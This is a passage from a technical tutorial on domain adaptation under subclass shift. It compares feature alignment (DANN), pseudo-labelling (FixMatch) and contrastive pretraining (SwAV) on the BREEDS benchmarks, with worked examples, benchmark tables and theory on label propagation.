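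### Dogs on top of cats

Consider again a version of Living-17 with only dogs and domestic cats, half of each in both domains. Let the encoder produce a single number per image, and let the label predictor answer "dog" when the number is positive. Here are two encoders:

| Images | Right pairing | Wrong pairing |
|---|---|---|
| Source dogs | +1 | +1 |
| Source cats | −1 | −1 |
| Target dogs | +1 | −1 |
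| Target cats | −1 | +1 |

The wrong pairing fails in the same way as the network that kept only coat colour. The label predictor makes no mistakes on the source and the domain classifier does no better than chance, but target accuracy is zero because the encoder maps every target dog onto the source cats and every target cat onto the source dogs. With the right pairing, target accuracy is 100%. Both encoders reach the lowest possible value of J.

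With all seventeen labels, there are 17! (about 356 trillion) ways to match the target classes one-to-one with the source classes. All of them align the domains perfectly, but only one is right for every class. Alignment can also be perfect when classes are split. Half of the papillons could align with source cats and half with source turtles, as long as other target images align with the source dogs.

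Training doesn't pick among these at random. A model trained the standard way on Living-17 already classifies 58% of the target images correctly, so most target animals probably start out nearer to their own class than to any other, and alignment may then move them the rest of the way. Alignment can fail on the others. If Great Pyrenees have ended up among the source wolves along with the white wolves, and too many target images lie there as a result, the encoder can improve the alignment by moving some of them out, but J doesn't favor moving the dogs over the wolves.

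*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which a simple encoder aligns points with opposite labels. Inputs are numbers on a line. The source runs from −1 to 0, with label 0 in its left half and label 1 in its right half. The target runs from 1 to 2, with label 1 in its left half and label 0 in its right half. The rule "label 1 between −½ and 1½" classifies both domains perfectly. The encoder adds 1 to every source point and subtracts 1 from every target point. Both domains then cover the range from 0 to 1 evenly, so they are perfectly aligned, but their labels are opposite at every point. Any classifier on these features is wrong in exactly one domain at each point, so its source and target error rates add up to 1. Alignment has therefore raised λ in the Ben-David bound from 0 to 1.

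### Eight images and a target error of one third

In these examples, nothing connects the target images to the source labels. Augmentation can connect them, because a tight crop of a bloodhound labeled "dog" may look much like a crop of a papillon. Shen and colleagues constructed a small case in which this only partly helps.

The case has eight images in two classes, which we can call dogs and cats. Dog 1 and cat 2 form the source. The target consists of dogs 3, 5 and 7 and cats 4, 6 and 8. The dogs stand in a ring, in the order 1, 3, 5, 7 and back to 1, and the cats stand in a matching ring, in the order 2, 4, 6, 8 and back to 2. A random alteration does one of the following:

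- It leaves the image as it is, with probability ρ.
- It turns the image into one of its two neighbours in the same ring, with probability α for each. Dog 1 can become dog 3 or dog 7.
- It turns the image into its counterpart in the other ring, with probability β. Dog 1 can become cat 2.
- It turns the image into one of the counterpart's two neighbours, with probability γ for each. Dog 1 can become cat 4 or cat 8.

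The probabilities add up to one, so ρ + 2α + β + 2γ = 1. Shen and colleagues assume that ρ is larger than α and β, which are both larger than γ.

To minimize the label loss, the network must label an altered source image that looks like dog 3 as "dog", because the image is more likely to come from dog 1 (probability α) than from cat 2 (probability γ). The same reasoning gives the right answer for 4, 7 and 8. But no single alteration turns a source image into dog 5 or cat 6, so the label loss doesn't depend on how the network labels these two. A network can therefore minimize it while calling dog 5 a cat and cat 6 a dog. That network gets two of the six target images wrong, an error of 1/3.

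The alignment term doesn't correct this mistake. Suppose the encoder maps images 1, 3, 6 and 7 to one point, which the label predictor classifies as "dog", and images 2, 4, 5 and 8 to another, which it classifies as "cat". Altered versions of the two source images are split equally between the points, as are those of the six target images. A quarter of the altered images at each point come from the source, the same share as in the whole set. The features therefore carry no information about the domain, and no other encoder could make the domain classifier perform worse. This encoder minimises the whole DANN objective, but its target error is 1/3. Swapping the points assigned to images 5 and 6 would make every prediction correct without changing the objective's value.

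The result shows that alignment does not help determine the labels of images that cannot be reached from the labelled ones. It proves only that a bad minimiser exists, and training might well find a good one. It also gives no reason to prefer standard training, which has a minimiser with the same two mistakes. Augmentation reduces the possible errors here, since every minimiser gets the four reachable target images right, whereas a minimiser could swap the labels of all the dogs and cats in the table. Contrastive pretraining can get all six target images right in this case because it also learns from the links between them.

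### When class proportions differ

Alignment also causes errors when class proportions differ between the two domains. Suppose that half of the source images are dogs, but 90% of the target images are. If the features have the same distribution in both domains, the label predictor predicts "dog" at the same rate in both. A rate of 50% matches the source, but makes at least 40% of the target predictions wrong. Raising the rate toward 90% lowers the minimum target error but raises the minimum source error by the same amount, so the two error rates always add up to at least 40%.

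Zhao and colleagues prove a general version for two labels, which also covers partial alignment:

εₛ(h) + εₜ(h) ≥ ½ (d_Y − d_Z)²

Here d_Y is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the class proportions of the two domains, and d_Z is the same distance between their feature distributions. This distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The inequality holds whenever d_Y is at least as large as d_Z. The proof goes in three steps from the true source proportions to the predicted source proportions, then to the predicted target proportions, then to the true target proportions. The lengths of these steps add up to at least d_Y. The middle step is no longer than d_Z, because predictions depend only on features, and each outer step is no longer than the square root of the error in that domain.

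In the example, d_Y is about 0.38, and perfect alignment makes d_Z zero, so the bound is about 7%. That is far below the 40% from simple counting, and Zhao and colleagues note that their bound is not always the tightest. The bound's size matters less than its direction, which is that closer alignment raises the lowest total error any classifier could achieve when class proportions differ. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls alignment methods "fundamentally flawed" in this situation. It proposes estimating the target's class proportions and weighting the labelled source images to match, which gives the variants IW-DANN and IW-CDANN.

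Zhao and colleagues also trained DANN on three collections of digit images whose class proportions differ. Target accuracy rose for fewer than ten iterations and then slowly fell, while accuracy on the source training images kept rising. This fits the bound, although a gradual drift into wrong pairings would produce the same curve.

The lower bound does not limit alignment on the standard BREEDS tasks, because their classes are balanced in both domains, which makes d_Y practically zero and the bound zero too. Errors can still be large when the bound is zero. In the example with numbers on a line, the class proportions match exactly, yet the errors add up to 1. The remaining risk on BREEDS is that alignment pairs classes wrongly across the domains.

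### How RLSbench compares the methods

How much damage wrong pairing does in practice is a question for experiments. The broadest comparison that includes BREEDS comes from Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023), in *RLSbench*, who tested thirteen adaptation methods on fourteen datasets and trained more than 30,000 models. The methods fall into three families:

- Five align features during training: DANN, CDANN, MCD, IW-DANN and IW-CDANN.
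- Four use pseudo-labels. FixMatch, Noisy Student and SENTRY work on images, and a simpler method called PseudoLabel stands in for them on text and tables.
- The rest are test-time methods, which take a finished network and adjust a small part of it to the target images.

The test-time methods are a form of alignment that takes little computation. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale each feature by its mean and standard deviation over the training images. BN-adapt replaces these means and standard deviations with those of the target images. TENT does the same and then tunes the layers' scaling to make the network's predictions on the target more confident. CORAL and its simplification DARE rescale the features so that their variances and correlations match across domains. All four methods match only a few summary statistics of the feature distribution.

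Garg and colleagues took unusual care to keep target labels out of training. They chose the learning rate and regularisation strength that gave standard training its best accuracy on held-out source images, then used the same values for every method. Settings specific to one method came from the paper that proposed it or from a standard software library. They also used held-out source accuracy to decide when to stop each run. For BREEDS, they trained a ResNet-18 from scratch.

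Garg and colleagues also gave every method, including standard training, the same strong augmentation. It consists of random flips and crops, a blanked-out block, and two operations drawn at random from a list that includes rotations, shears and changes of contrast. Many earlier comparisons set an augmented adaptation method against a baseline without augmentation, which makes it impossible to tell how much the target images contributed. For reference, RLSbench also includes standard training without augmentation.

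### Results on BREEDS

The appendix gives the following accuracies, in per cent. The last column is the plain average of the four tasks.

| Method | Entity-13 | Entity-30 | Living-17 | Non-living-26 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, no augmentation | 76.9 | 62.6 | 64.1 | 54.8 | 64.6 |
| Standard training, strong augmentation | 80.1 | 69.8 | 69.3 | 64.0 | 70.8 |
| DANN | 78.3 | 67.9 | 72.1 | 61.7 | 70.0 |
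| IW-DANN | 78.8 | 68.4 | 69.9 | 62.0 | 69.7 |
| CDANN | 79.7 | 68.5 | 70.7 | 62.5 | 70.4 |
| IW-CDANN | 79.3 | 69.3 | 70.7 | 64.5 | 70.9 |
| FixMatch | 80.3 | 70.0 | 72.9 | 63.0 | 71.5 |
| Noisy Student | 80.4 | 69.1 | 72.2 | 63.6 | 71.3 |
| SENTRY | 73.6 | 58.5 | 53.4 | 44.8 | 57.6 |
| BN-adapt | 78.0 | 68.1 | 68.8 | 62.6 | 69.4 |
| TENT | 78.0 | 68.1 | 68.8 | 63.0 | 69.5 |

The table's accuracies average over four target sets per task and several altered class proportions, so they do not measure subclass shift alone. The target sets are held-out images of the source subclasses, images of the new subclasses, and both kinds again from ImageNetV2, a later re-collection of ImageNet's test images. Only two of the four contain unseen subclasses, which is why the accuracies are higher than those Santurkar and colleagues reported. If a method improved accuracy only on new subclasses, the table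 would show about half of that gain.

The RLSbench results are discouraging for feature alignment. DANN scores about 2 points below standard training with augmentation on Entity-13, Entity-30 and Non-living-26, but almost 3 points above it on Living-17. CDANN follows the same pattern with smaller differences. The best alignment method averages 0.2 points above standard training, and FixMatch, the best method overall, averages 0.7 points above it.

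Strong augmentation without any target images raised the average by 6.2 points. Some of this gain came from ordinary flips and crops, which the unaugmented baseline also lacked, and some from better accuracy on familiar subclasses. DANN beat the unaugmented baseline by 5 points on BREEDS, but augmentation without alignment gained slightly more, so DANN's lead over that baseline is not evidence that aligning features helps.

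Living-17 is the only task where alignment seems to help. All four variants in the table beat standard training there, by 0.6 to 2.8 points. But DANN and IW-DANN, which differ only in the class weights, are 2.2 points apart on this task, so much of a gain that size may be due to chance. It's also unclear why alignment would help on Living-17 in particular. Living-17 and Non-living-26 both have only two source subclasses per superclass, yet three of the four variants lose accuracy on Non-living-26.

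SENTRY's poor scores are probably due more to this implementation than to the idea behind it. Garg and colleagues trained it from scratch, whereas the original procedure starts from a network already trained on the source data. They found its training unstable, especially on datasets such as BREEDS where the network had no pretraining. The table gives no scores for MCD or CORAL.

The test-time methods lose between 0.5 and 2.1 points on each of the four BREEDS tasks. On Camelyon, where the task is to detect tumours in tissue images from new hospitals, BN-adapt gained 8.8 points and DANN 9.7. The networks for both Camelyon and BREEDS were trained from scratch, so pretraining can't explain the difference. A more likely reason is that hospitals differ in ways that affect every image, such as stain colour. Such a change shifts the features of all classes together, and re-centring them can undo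 much of it, whereas swapping subclasses changes each class differently.

Altered class proportions hurt most methods. Garg and colleagues skewed the target's class proportions to varying degrees, and under the most severe skew every image method except Noisy Student tended to do worse than standard training. Two corrections recovered much of the lost accuracy: drawing target images so that their predicted labels are balanced, and reweighting the final predictions by an estimate of the true proportions. With both corrections, DANN averages 71.5% on the four BREEDS tasks and CDANN 72.2%, against 71.4% for standard training with reweighted predictions. Class proportions thus explain part of the deficit in the table, but even with both corrections the alignment methods lead by less than a point.

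### The cost of choosing without target labels

Garg and colleagues repeated the comparison with oracle selection of the stopping point, keeping the version of each network that did best on labelled target images. On vision data this raised accuracy by about 2 points for all methods. The gain grew as the class proportions became more skewed, and on tabular data it was about 8 points. The 2 points come only from choosing when to stop, and choosing learning rates by target accuracy as well would presumably raise accuracy further.

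Two points is more than the average gain of any method in the BREEDS table. Researchers who stop their adaptation method at its best target accuracy, but their baseline at its best source accuracy, could therefore report a respectable improvement from a method that does nothing. The falling curves on the digit datasets suggest how this happens with DANN. Target accuracy starts to fall while source accuracy is still rising, so source accuracy alone doesn't show when to stop training.

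## Pseudo-labelling and the theory of label propagation

The alignment objective can have the same value whether the papillons end up among the source dogs or among the source cats. Pseudo-labelling treats the two cases differently, because it guesses a label for each target image and trains on the guess. The basic procedure is:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled source images.
2. Use it to compute a probability for every superclass on each target image.
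3. Take the most probable superclass as the image's pseudo-label if its probability reaches a threshold τ. Otherwise ignore the image for now.
4. Continue training on the source labels and the pseudo-labels together, and recompute the pseudo-labels as the classifier changes.

When a classifier trains on its own guess for one image, the benefit has to come from the resulting change in its predictions for other images. For example, if it already gives a papillon a 97% probability of being a dog, training on "dog" only pushes that figure towards 100%.

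### FixMatch

*FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020) is the pseudo-labelling method used in most BREEDS experiments. It takes the pseudo-label from a weakly altered view of an image and trains the network to predict it from a strongly altered view of the same image. The weak alteration is a random flip and a shift of up to 12.5% in each direction. The strong one applies randomly chosen distortions and then blanks out a block of the image.

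Let p(k | x) be the probability that the network gives to label k for image x. FixMatch minimises ℓₛ + λℓᵤ, where

ℓₛ = average over labelled images x of log(1 / p(y | weak(x)))

ℓᵤ = average over unlabelled images u of 1[p(ŷ | weak(u)) ≥ τ] × log(1 / p(ŷ | strong(u)))

Here y is the true label of x, and ŷ is the most probable label for the weak view of u. 1[…] equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. Sohn and colleagues use τ = 0.95 and λ = 1 in most of their experiments, with seven unlabelled images for every labelled one.

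Suppose a target image shows a papillon, and the network produces these (invented) probabilities:

| View | Dog | Domestic cat | Fox | Other 14 labels together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Strong | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The weak view passes the threshold, so the pseudo-label is "dog". The loss on the strong view is log(1/0.40), about 0.92. If training raises the strong view's probability of "dog" to 0.60, the loss falls to 0.51. With its ears blanked out and its colours changed, this papillon may resemble others that the network classified with low confidence, and training on it makes the network more likely to classify those as dogs too. A Great Pyrenees with 0.55 for "wolf" and 0.40 for "dog" would add nothing to the loss at this stage, because 0.55 is below the threshold. Few images pass the threshold early in training and more do later, so Sohn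 and colleagues suggest that the method naturally progresses from easy images to hard ones.

On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, plain pseudo-labelling with 250 labelled images had an error of 49.8%, and FixMatch had an error of about 5.1%. But the labelled and unlabelled photographs came from the same distribution, so most of the photographs that received early pseudo-labels closely resembled labelled ones. A photograph of a papillon has no such close match when all the labelled dogs are of other breeds.

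### How confident mistakes reinforce themselves

A confidence threshold does not guarantee correct labels. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) showed in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* that naive pseudo-labelling overfits to its own wrong labels, which they call confirmation bias.

The following invented numbers illustrate how this could happen under subclass shift. Out of 100 photographs of Great Pyrenees, a network confidently labels 30 "dog" and 20 "wolf". The other 50 fall below the confidence threshold, and its best guess is right for half of them, so 55 of the 100 guesses are correct. The network then trains on the 50 confident labels and learns from the 20 wrong ones that big white animals in snow are wolves. It now confidently labels 30 of the remaining photographs "wolf" and 20 "dog". All 100 pass the threshold, but only 50 are correct, down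 from 55. The loss on the pseudo-labels can still be close to zero.

The danger of confirmation bias is greatest when a network is overconfident, as Yang and colleagues' standard network was on Living-17. Arazo and colleagues reduce this bias by blending pairs of training images and by requiring a minimum number of labelled images in every training batch. The minimum probably helps less under subclass shift, because the labelled images show only bloodhounds and Pekinese and can't directly correct a mistake about Great Pyrenees.

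Another safeguard is distribution alignment, an optional addition to FixMatch that encourages the predictions to have the same class proportions as the labelled data. In the example, it would lower the predicted probability of "wolf" if that label became too common overall. It relies on the target data having those proportions, which is true of BREEDS by design but may not be true elsewhere.

### A model in which labels spread

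Pseudo-labelling can correct mistakes or multiply them, depending on how the images are connected. *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2020) introduced an assumption about these connections, called expansion, which Cai and colleagues adapted to subclass shift.

Cai and colleagues divide the source into groups S₁, …, Sₘ and the target into groups T₁, …, Tₘ, and pair each Sᵢ with a Tᵢ that has the same true label. For "dog" in Living-17, one pair could be Pekinese with papillons and another bloodhounds with Great Pyrenees. Groups can also be much finer than breeds, as in the paper's example, which pairs "Poodles eating dog food" with "Labradors eating meat".

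The model uses the source labels through a teacher, a classifier that may be completely wrong on the target. In every source group, the teacher must give the correct label more often than any wrong label, by a margin of at least γ. For example, a teacher that is right on 90% of every source group has a margin of at least 0.8. The model also requires each target group to be at most r times as common in the target as its partner is in the source. For the breed pairs above, r = 1.

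Let B(x) be the set of views that small alterations of image x can produce. The consistency loss of a classifier g is

R(g) = the probability that g(x′) ≠ g(x) for at least one x′ in B(x),

where x comes from the source half of the time and from the target the other half. One deviating view is enough for an image to count. Even the true labelling may have some inconsistency, for example if an altered dog looks exactly like a wolf. The constant μ is an upper bound on this inconsistency.

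Two images in the same pair of groups are neighbours if they have a view in common. Write N(A) for the set of all neighbours of images in A, including A itself. The pairs satisfy (½, c)-expansion, for some c > 1, if every set A that makes up at most half of a pair has

P(N(A)) ≥ min(c × P(A), 1),

where P is the probability within that pair, with half of the weight on the source group and half on the target group.

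This is a strong requirement. Let A be all the Pekinese, which make up half of their pair, and let c = 1.5. Their neighbourhood must then cover at least three quarters of the pair. The Pekinese themselves are half of the pair, so at least another quarter must be papillons, which means that at least half of all papillons share a view with some Pekinese. In general, the share of papillons that do so must be at least c − 1, or all of them if c is 2 or more. Expansion therefore assumes that source and target subclasses are close together.

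### The theorem

The algorithm in the theory considers only classifiers with R(g) ≤ μ and chooses the one that disagrees least with the teacher on source images. Cai and colleagues assume that the set of available classifiers includes the true labelling. Under (½, c)-expansion, they prove that the chosen classifier satisfies

εₜ(g) ≤ max((c + 1)/(c − 1), 3) × 8rμ/γ.

In words, a correct label spreads as follows. The teacher labels most Pekinese "dog". Some Pekinese share a view with a papillon, and a consistent classifier has to give both the same label. That papillon shares views with other papillons, which must then be dogs too. The label stops spreading where shared views become rare, ideally at the edge of the class. The proof makes this precise:

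1. Call an image robust if the classifier gives it and all its altered views the same label. At most a fraction μ of images are not robust.
2. Robust neighbours have the same label, because they share a view.
3. Suppose that the classifier calls most of the Pekinese and papillons "dog" but calls a robust minority "cat". Any neighbour of this minority that lies outside it cannot be robust. Across all pairs, such neighbours make up at most a fraction μ of the images.
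4. By expansion, a large minority would have more outside neighbours than that, so the minority must be small. Counting the non-robust images as well, at most max((c + 1)/(c − 1), 3) × μ of all images deviate from the majority label of their pair.
5. The teacher's margin on the source then ensures that the majority label is correct for most pairs, weighted by how common they are. This step contributes the factor 8r/γ.

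With c = 1.5, r = 1, γ = 0.8 and μ = 0.001, the bound on the target error is 5%. With μ = 0.02 it is 100%, which is uninformative. The theorem is therefore useful only if very few images have a view that belongs to another class.

The paper has a second theorem for a weaker form of expansion, which exempts sets of images whose total probability is below q. The printed bound is (2 max(q, μ) + μ) × 8rμ/γ, but the paper's lemmas lead to 8r/γ in place of 8rμ/γ. The extra μ looks like a mistake. As μ goes to zero, the printed bound also goes to zero, but the bound from the lemmas still allows an error of 16rq/γ.

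The main advance over Wei and colleagues is that the teacher need not work on the target. Their bound for a classifier trained on pseudo-labels is

error ≤ 2/(c − 1) × (error of the pseudo-labels) + 2c/(c − 1) × μ.

The guarantee of Wei and colleagues requires an expansion factor c > 3 and pseudo-labels that are wrong for less than a third of each class, because a student model can amplify its teacher's mistakes. The standard ResNet-50 of Santurkar and colleagues misclassified 42% of the Living-17 target images, so its pseudo-labels would exceed the one-third limit in at least one class. Cai and colleagues avoid this limit by requiring strict consistency, whereas the objective of Wei and colleagues trades consistency off against agreement with the pseudo-labels.

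### Two breeds of dog, and strawberries and acorns

Expansion is hard to check because it concerns all possible images rather than a training set. Wei and colleagues prove that it holds with c = 1.5 for points from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution in many dimensions, even though two sampled points are almost never neighbours. For photographs, they searched the possible outputs of an image generator for correctly classified neighbours of misclassified images. They found some close by, while the nearest matches among 100,000 generated images were much further away. This supports expansion in general, but label propagation under subclass shift needs source images that have target images as neighbours.

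Pekinese and papillons are a favourable case. Both are small dogs with long coats, people photograph them in similar places, and a crop that hides the papillon's large ears removes one of the main differences. Many pictures of papillons plausibly have a near neighbour among all possible pictures of Pekinese. But expansion applies to every subset of up to half the pair, so pictures of papillons leaping over hurdles must also connect to the other pictures.

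In Entity-30's "fruit" class, strawberries are in the source and acorns in the target. Ordinary crops and colour changes make few, if any, acorns look like strawberries. The theory also allows acorns to be paired with other fruits, and a green acorn on a branch looks somewhat more like a Granny Smith apple, but a brown acorn on dead leaves does not obviously resemble any source fruit. If the acorns form a group with no links to other images, a classifier can label them all "vegetable" and still be perfectly consistent. The theoretical algorithm compares the classifier with its teacher only on source images, so it would not favour "fruit" over "vegetable" for the acorns.

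Stronger alterations would raise c by giving acorns more neighbours, but they would also raise μ by creating more views that fit two classes, such as a brown blur that could be an acorn or a beetle. Expansion requires alterations strong enough to connect strawberries with acorns but too weak to connect acorns with beetles, and such alterations may not exist.

One way round this is to add a third collection of unlabelled images that connects the two groups. Rose hips, for instance, which have their own ImageNet class, could connect strawberries and acorns because they are red like strawberries and smooth like acorns. Cai and colleagues extend their theorem to this case, which they call domain extrapolation. The expansion assumption then applies to the larger collection, so the source and target need not be direct neighbours.

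The theory also allows alterations to act on features instead of pixels, and Cai and colleagues rely on this in their experiment. They expect a good feature map to place subclasses of one superclass close together, so that expansion holds "to a certain extent". This is a hypothesis about the features, and they do not estimate c or μ.

### The Entity-30 experiment

Cai and colleagues made their own random split of Entity-30, with 157,487 labelled source images and 150,341 unlabelled target images. They started every network from a published ResNet-50 that had been pretrained on all of ImageNet without labels, using SwAV, a contrastive method that also sorts images into clusters. Even the source-only baseline had therefore already learned from unlabelled images of the target subclasses.

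The comparison included two alignment methods, DANN and MDD (margin disparity discrepancy). In MDD, a second classifier looks for ways to disagree with the main one on the target while agreeing on the source, and the features change to prevent this. The results, in per cent, are means and standard deviations over three runs:

| Method, starting from SwAV | Source accuracy | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|
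| Source labels only | 91.9 ± 0.2 | 56.7 ± 0.3 |
| DANN | 92.8 ± 0.5 | 61.0 ± 4.6 |
| MDD | 92.7 ± 0.5 | 64.0 ± 0.3 |
| FixMatch | 90.9 ± 0.2 | 72.6 ± 0.5 |

FixMatch gained 15.9 points over training on source labels alone and 8.7 over MDD. These differences are far larger than the variation between runs. DANN's results, however, varied so much that its rank relative to MDD is uncertain. Source accuracy fell by a point with FixMatch, although the theory allows the final classifier to outperform its teacher on the source as well.

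The settings favoured FixMatch somewhat. Every method trained for 30 passes through the data, but FixMatch started from the finished source-only network and so had 60 in total. The researchers ran DANN and MDD with a software library's defaults, whereas for FixMatch they tried λ = 1, 10 and 100 and chose 10. They do not say which data they used to choose it, so oracle selection is possible. About 4 of FixMatch's 16 points also depend on distribution alignment, which relies on an assumption about class proportions that BREEDS happens to satisfy. Without it, FixMatch reached 68.5%, which is still 4.5 points above MDD.

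Strong augmentation may account for some of the rest. The paper has no source-only baseline with the same distortions, and in RLSbench such a baseline came within 0.2 points of FixMatch on Entity-30, although half of the target sets there contained familiar subclasses. In *Complementary Benefits of Contrastive Learning and Self-Training Under Distribution Shift*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2023) gave both methods strong augmentation and still found FixMatch about 10 points ahead on Entity-30. Pseudo-labelling therefore probably contributes much of the improvement.

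Cai and colleagues also applied FixMatch after MDD on two datasets of office and household objects whose domains differ mainly in image style. Average accuracy rose from 89.2% to 89.8% on Office-31 and from 68.0% to 69.6% on Office-Home. They suggest that alignment removes the difference in style and label propagation then handles any remaining subclass shift.

The Entity-30 result fits the theory but is not a close test of it. FixMatch samples random alterations of an image, while R(g) counts an image if the prediction changes on any altered view. FixMatch also trains on target pseudo-labels, which the theoretical algorithm never uses. A more direct test would compare superclasses, since expansion predicts large gains for closely related subclasses and little for isolated ones like acorns. The paper reports only averages over the thirty superclasses.

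### The best solution and the path to it

The theorem describes the classifier that solves the optimisation problem exactly. Training may never reach it, and Cai and colleagues state that they do not study the optimisation process. Garg and colleagues object that the analysis leaves out the difficulty of spreading labels step by step. If the useful alterations are rare, a finite training run may hardly ever sample them.

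Suppose, as an invented example, that one random alteration in 10,000 makes a particular papillon look like a Pekinese. Over 30 passes, the chance of sampling such a view is about 0.3%, so the network would almost certainly never train on it. R(g) would still count this view in full, because it covers every possible alteration. Training can also settle on the wrong label if "wolf" reaches the Great Pyrenees before "dog" does, even though the best solution has the right one.

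Cai and colleagues have a version of their theorem for finite data, in which the extra error terms shrink as the number of images grows. It still assumes an exact solution, so this objection still applies. They mention a refined result by Wei and colleagues that covers repeated rounds of training, but it requires pseudo-labels that are mostly correct on the target and a c much larger than 1. This brings back the condition that subclass shift tends to violate.

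*Cycle Self-Training for Domain Adaptation* (2021) constructs cases in which standard pseudo-labelling fails and proves that a modified version works under an expansion assumption. Garg and colleagues track each update in a simplified linear model, where the outcome depends on how good the first classifier is on the target. In their experiments with deep networks on the same artificial data, pseudo-labelling could lower accuracy by more than 10 points when the networks fitted confident but wrong labels. Strong augmentation helped to prevent this.

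## Contrastive pretraining compared with alignment and pseudo-labelling

Pseudo-labelling starts from a classifier trained only on bloodhounds and Pekinese, so the classifier's early mistakes about Great Pyrenees can become training data. Contrastive pretraining avoids this risk because the encoder φ first learns its features by matching altered views of unlabelled images from both domains. Only the second step uses labelled source images, to train either the whole network (fine-tuning) or just the last layer (a linear probe).

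Neither step is designed to make the source look like the target. The method relies on aggressive augmentations, including crops that keep as little as 8% of an image. Small crops of a papillon and a Pekinese may both show only long fur, so the encoder has to give them similar features. It also has to keep each crop close to other views of the same dog. Papillons should therefore end up nearer to Pekinese than to crabs, even if the two breeds remain easy to tell apart.

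### How SwAV learns features

Comparing every view with every other view takes a lot of computation. Caron, Misra and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features by Contrasting Cluster Assignments*, avoid it in SwAV by comparing views through clusters. For two views of the same image, it works as follows:

1. The encoder turns the views into two vectors of length 1, z₁ and z₂.
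2. The network compares each vector with K prototypes, which are learned vectors that act as cluster centres. The closer a view is to a prototype, the higher the probability of that prototype. Call the two sets of probabilities p₁ and p₂.
3. A separate calculation assigns each view to the prototypes, mostly to the nearest ones, but with the constraint that each batch of images spreads evenly over all K. Call these assignments, or codes, q₁ and q₂.
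4. Training adjusts the encoder and the prototypes so that each view predicts the code of the other.

The loss for the pair is

Σₖ q₂(k) log(1 / p₁(k)) + Σₖ q₁(k) log(1 / p₂(k)).

If SwAV did not have to spread images evenly across prototypes, the network could assign every image to the same prototype and predict every code perfectly. This constraint pushes different images apart, which is why SwAV counts as contrastive even though it never compares two images directly.

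SwAV also uses more than two views of each image, with two large crops and several small, low-resolution ones. It predicts the code of each large crop from all the other crops, so the network may have to predict the cluster of a whole dog from a patch of fur. On ordinary ImageNet, a linear classifier on frozen SwAV features reached 75.3% with a ResNet-50, against 76.5% for a network trained entirely with labels. The linear classifier was trained with labels for all thousand classes, so the result doesn't show how SwAV features handle unseen subclasses.

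For BREEDS, Shen and colleagues used ten prototypes per superclass, or 170 for Living-17. Living-17 has 68 subclasses, so each can have several clusters, and the loss does not determine which clusters belong under "dog". The model has to learn that in the second step, from bloodhounds and Pekinese alone.

### Four images and their links

Shen and colleagues use an example with four images to explain why this can work: a sketch and a photograph of a clock, and a sketch and a photograph of a butterfly. The same mathematics applies to a source dog, a source cat, a target dog and a target cat, where the source and target animals are different breeds.

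A random alteration can turn any of the four into any other. Suppose it has these (invented) probabilities:

- It leaves class and domain unchanged with probability ρ′ = 0.60.
- It changes only the domain, for example from source dog to target dog, with probability α′ = 0.20.
- It changes only the class, for example from source dog to source cat, with probability β′ = 0.15.
- It changes both with probability γ′ = 0.05.

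Contrastive training draws an image at random, alters it twice and treats the two results as a pair that belongs together. Shen and colleagues collect the probabilities of all such pairs in an adjacency matrix A. A source dog and a target dog form a pair with probability ½(ρ′α′ + β′γ′), or about 0.064. If the two views were unrelated, each of the sixteen ordered pairs would have a probability of 1/16. Multiplying A by 16 therefore gives the frequency of each pair relative to chance:

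| | Source dog | Source cat | Target dog | Target cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source dog | 1.70 | 0.80 | 1.02 | 0.48 |
| Source cat | 0.80 | 1.70 | 0.48 | 1.02 |
| Target dog | 1.02 | 0.48 | 1.70 | 0.80 |
| Target cat | 0.48 | 1.02 | 0.80 | 1.70 |

The links between images take only four values: ρ = 1.70 (same class and domain), α = 1.02 (same class, different domain), β = 0.80 (different class, same domain) and γ = 0.48 (both different).

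The theory replaces the SwAV loss with the spectral contrastive loss, which is easier to analyse:

−2 × (average of φ(x)·φ(x⁺) over pairs that belong together) + (average of (φ(x)·φ(x′))² over random pairs).

Minimising it is the same as choosing features whose products φ(x)·φ(x′) come as close as possible to the numbers in the table. With four features per image the match could be exact. With three, the encoder has to give something up, and the eigenvectors of the matrix show what. An eigenvector is a pattern of values, one per image, that the matrix only multiplies by a constant, its eigenvalue. This matrix has four:

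| Pattern | Source dog | Source cat | Target dog | Target cat | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | + | + | + | + | ρ + α + β + γ = 4.00 |
| Domain | + | + | − | − | ρ + β − α − γ = 1.00 |
| Class | + | − | + | − | ρ + α − β − γ = 1.44 |
| Crossed | + | − | − | + | ρ + γ − α − β = 0.36 |

The best three features are the patterns with the three largest eigenvalues. The crossed pattern, which groups source dogs with target cats, has the smallest eigenvalue, so it is excluded. This happens whenever α and β are both larger than γ, meaning that an alteration is less likely to change both class and domain than to change only one of them.

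The constant feature is the same for every image, which leaves two that matter. Each is half the square root of its eigenvalue, with the sign from the table:

| | Domain feature | Class feature |
|---|---|---|
| Source dog | +0.5 | +0.6 |
| Source cat | +0.5 | −0.6 |
| Target dog | −0.5 | +0.6 |
| Target cat | −0.5 | −0.6 |

The two source images differ only in the class feature, so the widest-margin linear classifier trained on them uses that feature alone and puts its boundary at zero. It classifies both target images correctly without any target labels. The domains remain almost as far apart as the classes (1.0 against 1.2), and a second linear classifier could tell the domains apart perfectly. This separation, which feature alignment would penalise, does no harm here because domain and class vary along different directions.

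### When the labels flip

The outcome depends on the alterations. Keep ρ′ at 0.60, but let an alteration change only the domain with probability 0.05, only the class with probability 0.20, and both with probability 0.15. The links become α = 0.48, β = 1.02 and γ = 0.80, so a target dog now has stronger links to source cats than to source dogs. The class pattern has the smallest eigenvalue, 0.36, and drops out, while the crossed pattern stays in:

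| | Domain feature | Crossed feature |
|---|---|---|
| Source dog | +0.6 | +0.5 |
| Source cat | +0.6 | −0.5 |
| Target dog | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| Target cat | −0.6 | +0.5 |

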